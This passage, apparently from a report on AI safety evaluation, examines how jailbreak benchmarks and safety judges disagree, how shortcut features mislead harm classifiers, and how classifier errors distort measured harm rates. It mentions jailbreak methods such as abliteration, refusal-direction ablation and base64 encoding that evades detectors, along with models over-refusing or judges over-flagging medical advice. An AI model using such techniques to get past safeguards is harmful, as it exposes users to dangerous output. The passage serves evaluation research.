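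Larger comparisons have found even less agreement. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on about 563,000 responses from 16 models and found a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.23. For pairs of judges, kappa ranged from 0.033 to 0.668. Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then ask the model to combine the answers. To get cleaner training data, the team kept only responses that every judge called safe or at least five of the seven called harmful. This removed 45% of the responses and necessarily raised kappa, to about 0.81. The higher figure is therefore little evidence of agreement on cases that are hard to judge.

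Judges also disagree more on some subjects than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges gave fairly similar verdicts on violence but differed more on advice in regulated domains. One judge, Anthropic's Haiku model, marked most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it. Such a judge might flag most of the chatbot's conversations, including those where it sensibly told the user to see a doctor.

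### How much depends on the cutoff?

Raising the cutoff on Wan and colleagues' five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered both the success rate and agreement with the human labels, with kappa falling from 0.65 to 0.31.

A cutoff can also change which model looks safer. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses from each of two models on a 1-to-5 harm scale. Model A gets ten 5s and ninety 1s, while Model B gets four 5s, sixteen 3s and eighty 1s. Model A looks worse if only 5s count as harmful (10% against 4%), but Model B looks worse if 3s also count (20% against 10%). Both cutoffs are valid, since the first counts only severe failures and the second includes partial ones.

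*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined small language models on tests whose judges can score a response 0.5, meaning "ambiguous". Researchers can reasonably count such a response as harmful or not, or leave it out. This choice substantially changed the models' ranking on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. The ranking was more stable on Simple Safety Tests, which produced fewer ambiguous labels. If studies reported the share of ambiguous scores, readers could see how much this choice might matter.

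Small changes in a judge's instructions can also push responses across a fixed cutoff. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy given to language-model judges. Scores before and after the rewording had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Flips on that scale matter more when harmful responses are rare. In a study like Wan and colleagues', where the true rate was around 5%, there could be as many flips as harmful responses.

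### Swapping prompts and scorers

A safety benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer that turns responses into a result, and either could cause two benchmarks to disagree about a model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separated the two by pairing every prompt set with every scorer from five benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions), which gave 25 combinations. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so we might expect them to agree.

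The study ran the combinations on 13 open-weight models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models modified to remove refusals, and six versions that others had trained further, for example on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

Different benchmarks' scorers gave very different results on the same responses. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked about 97% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45% of them unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. StrongREJECT's rates how specific and convincing the response is, as well as whether it refuses.

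To compare the effects of scorers and prompts, Khan and Hadfield-Menell held the prompts fixed, swapped the scorers, and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting unsafe rates. They then held the scorer fixed and swapped the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 (15.5 percentage points) for swapping scorers and 0.099 for swapping prompts. Swapping scorers had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The five prompt sets are also alike, because they come from similar policies and consist of requests a model should refuse. Prompts from ordinary users might have changed the rates much more.

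A scorer here means the judge model together with its instructions, scale and cutoff, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The strictest scorer, JailbreakBench's, varied least when the prompts changed (0.056, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT's). The paper attributes this to the scorer's clear threshold, but a scorer that rarely flags anything also has less room to vary.

The prompts affected how much the scorers disagreed. They disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.197. HarmEval's creators had used Perspective API to select prompts with toxicity scores above 0.7. This tends to select nasty wording, but a response to a nastily worded prompt isn't necessarily clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The scorers disagreed least on the prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose creators had looked for specific and answerable requests.

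### The multitrait-multimethod test

Two benchmarks might rank models alike on privacy only because some models do badly in every harm category. Evidence that benchmarks agree about the same harm (convergent evidence) therefore needs to be paired with evidence that they separate one harm from another (discriminant evidence). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod* test, which examines both together. The "traits" are the things a researcher wants to measure, and the "methods" are different ways to measure them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods.

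For the fraud category, the test works as follows.

1. On each benchmark that covers fraud, rank the 13 models by how often they respond unsafely to the fraud prompts.
2. Correlate the rankings from each pair of benchmarks and take the average. This is the convergent correlation, and for fraud it was 0.842.
3. Within each benchmark, correlate the fraud ranking with the ranking for every other category, such as malware or adult content, and take the average. This is the discriminant correlation, which was 0.813.
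4. Compare the two. The category passes if the convergent correlation is higher.

Fraud passes, but only just. Privacy fails badly, with a convergent correlation of 0.290 and a discriminant one of 0.685.

These are Spearman correlations, which depend only on ranks. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of n models without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

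With 13 models, a correlation of 0.842 means a model's position typically differs by about two places between rankings (the square root of the average squared difference). At 0.290 the difference is about four and a half places, not much better than the 5.3 expected from random rankings. A model's rank on one benchmark's privacy prompts is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another's. It is a better predictor of the model's rank on the same benchmark's prompts about quite different harms, where the typical difference is about three places. The ranking seems to depend more on the benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

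Political campaigning (0.372 against 0.759) and hate, harassment and violence (0.387 against 0.719) failed in much the same way. The scorers disagreed most on prompts in grey areas, such as those asking how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers flagged any substantial explanation, while others flagged only practical steps. Broad scorers sometimes flagged a refusal because it went on to discuss the sensitive topic.

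The four passes are weaker evidence than the three clear failures. Fraud passed by 0.029 and the other three by less than 0.01, which are very small margins with only 13 models. Including models with their refusals removed probably also raised every correlation, since those models comply with nearly everything. The failures could also have arisen because the researchers matched categories by name, and two sets of "privacy" prompts may ask about different things. In that case, both benchmarks might be good measures of different harms, but their privacy scores still wouldn't be interchangeable.

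*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 48 benchmarks, after excluding unreliable tests. Tests of abilities such as reasoning agreed with one another fairly consistently, but tests meant to measure the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between tests were near or below zero.

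BBQ is a popular test of social bias, and often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, with an average difference of 0.15 in the correlation.

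Desai and colleagues also found that the use of a language-model judge predicted similar rankings between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Their analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept, because it covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and only the refusal tests used such judges. The finding therefore doesn't establish that benchmarks mostly measure their judges. The overall pattern did not depend on their default judge, since replacing it on four benchmarks barely changed the results.

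*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the measurement method affects the result. It compares models' answers to the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model judged the open-ended answers, while a simpler procedure extracted the multiple-choice ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

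### Does one trait explain a HarmBench score?

Even a single benchmark may mix several kinds of behaviour. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether one general tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain results on HarmBench. They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several tests.

Four of its datasets might measure this trait, but three no longer distinguish between most models. Average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful part of XSTest, and prompts from Ganguli and colleagues' red-team data, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three tests might still separate weaker models, but differences between current models in the combined refusal score come mostly from HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 0.67.

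The team analysed HarmBench with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Here the test-takers were 81 models and the questions were 398 prompts. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates strong from weak models. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher and a is 2, it is 88%. The version above has one dimension because each model has a single θ. A three-dimensional version gives each model three abilities, and the team assigned them to HarmBench's three kinds of prompt: direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

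The method allows prompts to differ in difficulty, so a single trait can explain why a model passes easy prompts and fails hard ones. Evidence against a single trait would be that different models do well on different kinds of prompt in a way that difficulty can't explain.

To compare the versions, the researchers fitted them to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. They measured error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version assigned to the actual result. Lower values are better, and always guessing 50% would give 0.693.

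| Version | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters per prompt | 0.470 |
| One dimension, difficulty only | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three parameters per prompt | 0.322 |
| Three dimensions, two parameters per prompt | 0.258 |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 makes the case against a single trait look stronger than it is. The two-parameter version includes the difficulty-only version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. It fitted them much worse, so something probably went wrong in the estimation. It is fairer to compare the difficulty-only version, at 0.322, with the three-dimensional model, at 0.258. Between those two, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. All five random splits of the data favoured three dimensions.

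Much of the difference may come from copyright. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but ability on copyright requests correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. The judge may also contribute. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's prompt on HarmBench and found that the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, more than for any other category.

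Without the copyright prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. That comparison used the same one-dimensional version that had fitted badly before, so I would not put much weight on it. There is a strong case that HarmBench mixes copyright with something else, and a weaker one that the remaining prompts measure more than one trait.

The team then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability and found 13 prompts with clearly different pass rates. When they matched models separately within each kind of prompt, only one remained. The 13 differences may come from combining unlike prompts into a single score, rather than from something peculiar to each company. The matching could also have hidden real differences, because the researchers estimated ability from the same prompts they were testing.

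These results depend on a strict cutoff. Two language models scored each response, and it passed only if both gave it full marks. A more lenient rule or HarmBench's own classifier might produce a different pattern.

Comparisons across benchmarks give stronger evidence that there are several traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so they seem to measure much the same thing. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can improve on the first two and get worse on the third just by refusing more.

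The researchers named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they warn that the names only summarise which benchmarks go together. The contextual harm factor needs particular caution because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching. It could reflect a kind of harm, the scoring method, or both.

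### Can one score still identify the extremes?

Someone who uses these benchmarks could accept all of this and still argue that a rough measure can tell a very safe model from a very unsafe one. Stewart and colleagues concede that a combined score can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

There is good evidence that different judges can agree on large differences in safety. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges scored refusal-direction ablation as far more successful than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Google's Gemma was among the three safest models in every combination they ranked, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. All 12 judge prompts in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked the same model first and the same model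 last, or very nearly so.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One finance model in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study moved across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the prompts and scorer. Buyers usually have to choose between similar models, for which the ranking is least reliable, rather than between a careful model and one whose refusals somebody has removed.

The extremes in these studies also come from refusal-direction ablation and abliteration, which both make models stop refusing. Nearly any judge can tell a refusal from an answer, so agreement about these cases shows only that the judges can all detect a large drop in refusals. They might still disagree about two models that both answer, one with good advice and the other with dangerous advice.

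Benchmarks that test different behaviours may rank models differently, even at the top and bottom. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The four rankings matched no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, but not on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack them.

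Results from only a few models can overstate or understate how well safety measures agree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over four safety benchmarks would distinguish six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so six models are too few to tell whether the average is nearly useless or quite good.

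Even a stable ranking of models would not tell the developer of the health chatbot how often users delay care, because judges can agree on the order of every model while reporting very different rates. If the developer wants to compare two drafts of its own chatbot, both will probably be polite and willing to answer, and they may differ only in the quality of their advice.

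## Can a classifier match its labels without detecting harm?

A classifier can match its labels almost perfectly without detecting harm if another feature of the text correlates with the label. In red-team data, harmful responses tend to differ from harmless ones in topic and tone, and they seldom open with an apology. Topic, tone and apologies are *shortcut features*, meaning they correlate with the label but are not what it is meant to record.

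### A classifier that reads only topic words

Suppose a classifier flags any response that contains a word from a short list, such as "bomb", "poison" or "overdose", and ignores everything else. Here is how it would do on two invented test sets, each with 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. In the first, the harmful responses come from red-teaming and the harmless ones mostly from homework help, so a response's topic nearly always indicates whether it is harmful. In the second, harmful and harmless responses are equally likely to contain a listed word.

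| Response | First set | Second set | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | 95 | 50 | Right |
| Harmful, without one | 5 | 50 | Wrong |
| Harmless, with a listed word | 5 | 50 | Wrong |
| Harmless, without one | 95 | 50 | Right |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | |

On the first set, the classifier has a kappa of 0.90, higher than the 0.81 of the best judge in Wan and colleagues' comparison. Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance, so it doesn't correct for the real link between topic and harm in this set. On the second set, kappa is 0. The classifier had the same fault on the first set, where it got all ten exceptional responses wrong, but ten errors in 200 look like ordinary noise.

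The hypothetical health chatbot would produce many of these exceptions. If it tells a parent whose child has drunk bleach to call a poison centre, the response contains a listed word but is good advice. If it tells someone to sleep off an aching left arm, the response contains no listed word but could be fatal.

Real test sets have the same weakness. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a signal inside a language model that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. It separated them better when the safe prompts were routine requests to an assistant than when they came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts include one about disposing of hazardous medical waste.

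### Identity terms and dialect

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the test set, a classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay", based on that word alone, would be right more than half the time.

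The team wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]" to expose the fault, and filled them with a range of identity terms. Because the wording is otherwise the same, any difference in the classifier's scores for a template comes from the identity term. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tended to be shorter and the classifier could have learned to use length as a shortcut.

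The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Repairing the classifier raised its AUC on the templates from 0.952 to 0.960. On an ordinary sample of comments, the AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer the repaired classifier.

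A classifier can also use dialect as a shortcut. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used set of tweets in which the label "offensive" correlated with African American English (r = 0.42). They trained a classifier on these tweets and compared its errors on African American English with its errors on white-aligned English, inferring each tweet's dialect from its words.

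| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on the dialect it treated worse. This is possible because raters had labelled nearly all of the African American English tweets offensive. The classifier mislabelled 46.3% of the tweets in this group that raters had not labelled offensive, but only 5.7% of the group as a whole. Tweets not labelled offensive can therefore have made up at most about 12% of the group (0.057 / 0.463), so the errors on them had little effect on accuracy.

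Some of those labels were probably wrong. In a second experiment, Sap and colleagues asked people whether a tweet could offend anyone. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for African American English tweets was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. A classifier that reproduced such labels exactly would pass any test that scored it against them.

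Later researchers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of dialect. This substantially cut false positives on African American English, with little effect on overall performance. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the dialect is still flagged disproportionately, and that reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, often give it lower scores.

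*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested newer systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs or profanity, and on harmless ones that resemble hate, such as a comment quoting a hateful remark to object to it. In English, a toxicity classifier ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. Three guard models, which are language models built to screen for unsafe content, scored 0.73, 0.84 and 0.87. Individual human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure, although the English test set kept only cases on which most annotators agreed.

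So the guard models respond to more than vocabulary. The best of them missed under 1% of the hateful English statements but also flagged 61% of the harmless ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since their makers built them to judge chatbot requests, not hate speech. The hateful and harmless statements also weren't matched in pairs, so they may differ in other ways.

Some harms can't be detected from the message alone. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise present. A classifier that sees only the message has to give it the same score in both cases.

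### An apology in front of a harmful answer

Many chatbots apologise when they refuse a request, so safe responses often begin with an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether language-model judges rely on that apology. They showed 11 judges two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start. In one example, the chatbot apologised, said it could not respond, and then supplied the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

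The two copies are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer, and most of the other judges also tended to favor it. Command R tended to favor the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and adding apologies to one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Making responses longer without changing their meaning shifted it by less than 2.5 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

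The judges that agreed best with human raters were not consistently the least affected by apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that agreement is a poor guide because, if 80% of the responses that people labelled safe contain an apology, a judge that detects apologies and a judge that detects safety will both agree with the labels most of the time. To tell the two judges apart, a researcher needs harmful responses with apologies and safe responses without them.

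### Labels that come from how the text was made

Unlike in the cases above, some labels are assigned without anyone reading the text. A research team might ask a language model for 1,000 harmful responses and 1,000 safe ones, and label each by the instruction that produced it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels *provenance-inherited*. The labels may all be correct, but if the instruction for harmful responses also happens to produce longer ones, a rule that uses only length can reproduce the labels.

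Their test is to build that rule on purpose. They train deliberately limited predictors, known as *surface-only baselines*, on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters, and see how many labels these reproduce. They then define the *validation power* of a set of labels as

validation power = (human agreement with the labels) − (best surface-only agreement),

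with both terms corrected for chance. Suppose people score 0.80 and the baseline 0.78. A judge that scores 0.79 has shown almost nothing, because it could have done that without understanding a word.

The team ran the baselines on public datasets that researchers use to check judges and reward models. Most of these datasets contain pairs of responses with the better one labeled, so random guessing would be right half the time.

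| Label set | Labels the surface-only baseline reproduced |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| A set with provenance-inherited labels | 99.6% |

RewardBench keeps the better response no longer than the worse one in an attempt to remove the influence of length. This creates a new shortcut, since choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

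A baseline of 62% shows that a judge with 80% agreement could have earned part of its score from surface features, but it does not prove that the judge did. The results also don't fit the theory well. Labels from people who read the responses should be harder to reproduce than inherited ones, yet the set with human votes was the easiest of the four public sets. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether their definition is incomplete or the voters liked longer answers. They also did not measure how much an inherited set inflates a judge's apparent accuracy, which would require another round of human labelling. The 99.6% comes from a single dataset that some of the same researchers built.

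*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of harmful prompts. Attackers sometimes disguise a harmful request by encoding it, for instance in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector separated them from the harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple statistic about the mix of characters scored 0.997 or above, because the encoding alone was enough to tell the two groups apart. When the researchers encoded both kinds of prompt, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance.

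### Edits that change the harm and edits that don't

A surface-only baseline tests the labels. Researchers can test the judge itself by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, the health chatbot might tell a user with chest pain and sweating, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Adding "I'm sorry to hear that" at the start leaves the advice just as safe, so the verdict should stay the same. Changing "now" to "if it still hurts tomorrow" is a similarly small edit, but it makes the advice dangerous, so the verdict should change.

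Chen and colleagues call the share of harmless edits that don't change the verdict *invariance*, and the share of meaningful edits that do change it *sensitivity*. A study has to report both, because a judge can get perfect invariance by calling everything safe, or perfect sensitivity by changing its verdict after every edit. Most earlier tests of judges, including the one with apologies, measured only invariance.

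They measured invariance and sensitivity for seven judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One kind of edit turned "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Three people independently decided whether each edit changed the claim. The judges averaged 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%. The judges most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may", which is worrying for medical advice, where removing a hedge can turn "this is probably nothing" into "this is nothing".

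However, overclaiming in science is different from harm, so we can't assume the 0.319 applies to safety judges. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models. Two of the five kinds of supposedly harmless edit were dropped because the annotators could not agree that they were harmless. One annotator in three thought adding a descriptive detail changed the claim. Similar disputes would arise over harm, since people would first have to agree on which edits make a response more dangerous.

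### Applying the same rule to another part of the text

A score and a proxy label can also agree because both come from the same few words. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines a score meant to find prompts that one model refuses and another answers. The score compares the first 50 characters of the two responses and rises as their wording diverges. The proxy label comes from a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases in the same 50 characters and records a disagreement if only one response has them.

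On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts, the score had an AUC of 0.985 against the keyword rule but only 0.592 against a judge that read both responses in full. The prompt "What's the best way of stealing a car?" shows why. One model opened with "I cannot provide instructions" and the other with a stock phrase about its thinking process. The openings look very different and only one contains a refusal phrase, so both the score and the rule indicate a disagreement. But the second model also refused later in its response. Eleven of the 13 pairs the rule flagged were like this.

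Weon and Kang's audit keeps the score unchanged but applies the same keyword rule only to the text after the first 50 characters, because the whole response would still include the opening. On XSTest, the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.693. We would expect such a drop if much of the original agreement came from words that the score and the rule shared. The drop doesn't prove this, because the later text may contain fewer refusal phrases for the rule to find.

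Agreement that survives the audit also does not show that a score measures the right thing. In a question-answering test, a score based on the first 50 characters predicted whether the correct answer's words would appear later in the text (0.634) but not whether the response was correct (0.513). The beginning of a text carries information about the rest, but that information may be unrelated to the target. The audit can therefore suggest why a proxy misleads, but establishing that it misleads requires comparing it with the target label.

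The team got better evidence that the score depended on the models' stock openings by deleting those openings from responses to OR-Bench. The score's agreement with the keyword rule fell from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same amount of text at random lowered it by only 0.042. The score's agreement with the judge's reading of the full responses was at chance both before and after the openings were deleted (0.517 and 0.521).

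The audit left 13 of 20 test cases undecided, including OR-Bench, where too many pairs had identical scores. The XSTest result is also uncertain, because the two models disagreed on 15.6% of prompts by the judge's assessment but 2.8% by human reviewers' assessment. No real system uses this 50-character score, which the researchers chose because it makes the mechanism easy to see.

### Harmful requests and harmful responses

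A classifier may match its labels exactly without detecting harm. Many safety classifiers judge the prompt, and their developers check how well they separate malicious prompts from innocent ones. A high score may correctly identify a malicious request, but it does not establish that a harmful response is more likely, because the response also depends on the model that receives the prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B. Their score estimates whether a prompt is harmful from the model's attention patterns before it starts writing a response. They gave the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each once plainly and once inside a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 5% to 27%, but they lowered the score's AUC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones from 0.936 to 0.803.

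Among the 100 jailbroken harmful requests, the AUC for predicting which would succeed was 0.220. This means a randomly chosen successful attack would score lower than a randomly chosen failed one 78% of the time. The team then set a threshold that blocked about 5% of harmless prompts and checked which attacks it stopped.

| | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 73 | 27 |
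| Blocked by the filter | 31 | 4 |
| Let through | 42 | 23 |

The filter would have kept four harmful responses from reaching a user. But most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, and the success rate among those it let through rose from 27% to 35%. Counting blocked attacks would therefore have greatly overestimated the harm it prevented.

Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a jailbreak may weaken the features the score uses to detect harmful requests, and separately make the model more likely to comply. A second score, which used the same internal features but was trained on the outcomes of attacks, predicted success with an AUC of 0.930, so the features did contain the information needed.

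With only 27 successes, the exact figures are uncertain (the AUC of 0.220 has a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343). Language models also supplied all the outcome labels, and a second judge counted only 14 of the 27 as successes, though the AUC was the same. When the team repeated the test with three target models and three versions of the score, the AUC was clearly below chance in six of the nine combinations and indistinguishable from chance in the other three. These results give good reason not to use a malice score to predict success, but less reason to expect that higher scores will always go with less success.

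A prompt classifier would be even less useful for the health chatbot, because the prompt is the same whether the chatbot replies "call an ambulance" or "get some rest".

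## How do classifier errors change a measured harm rate?

A classifier may make mistakes because it relies on apologies, topic words or something nobody has noticed. Whatever the cause, if researchers know how often it misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones, they can calculate how these mistakes change the measured harm rate.

### From the true rate to the measured one

Let t be the true share of harmful responses, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. The classifier flags a share r of the harmful responses and a share f of the harmless ones, so the measured rate m is, on average,

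m = r × t + f × (1 − t).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to the attack success rate. We can check it using Wan and colleagues' results for OpenAI's moderation classifier, where the true rate was 4.6%, recall was 27.1% and the false positive rate was 4.54%. The formula gives 0.271 × 0.046 + 0.0454 × 0.954 ≈ 0.056, which matches the 5.6% the classifier flagged.

The same formula can be written as

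m = f + (r − f) × t.

The measured rate changes linearly with the true rate, from f when no response is harmful to r when every response is harmful. For the moderation classifier, these endpoints are 4.5% and 27%, so an increase of 10 percentage points in the true rate would raise the measured rate by only 2.3 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals f / (f + 1 − r). For the moderation classifier that is 5.9%, close to the true rate of 4.6%, which is why its measured rate looked so accurate. With the same error rates, its measured rate would be about 5% if the true rate were 1%, and about 9% if the true rate were 20%.

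### Two equally harmful systems with different scores

If a classifier has the same error rates on two systems, their measured harm rates at least rank them correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the error rates differ. They state the true rates, the accuracy and the measured rates, which are enough to calculate the recall and false positive rate.

| | System A | System B |
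|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The systems are equally harmful and the judge is equally accurate on both, but System B looks much worse because the judge flags its responses more readily. Statisticians call this *differential* error. It can also hide large differences. If System A's true rate were 73%, its measured rate would be 60%, the same as System B's, even though System B's true rate is only 50%.

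A larger test set would make the wrong measured rates more precise but would not correct them. Checking that the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems is not enough either.

In Wan and colleagues' study, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3 because it missed a larger share of Llama-3's harmful responses. It detected 17 of 22 from Llama-2, but only 10 of 26 from Llama-3.

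Chouldechova and colleagues collect other examples from published work. One research team noticed that its judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. A judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may produce garbled responses that a judge wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report a judge's errors separately for each target system and jailbreak, which few do.

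### When harm is rare

Suppose the health chatbot gives dangerous advice to wait in 0.1% of its conversations. The developer has replaced the borrowed classifier with a much better one, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 conversations, we would expect the following.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
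| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, even though the classifier labels about 99% of the conversations correctly. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged conversations are harmful, a precision of about 9%.

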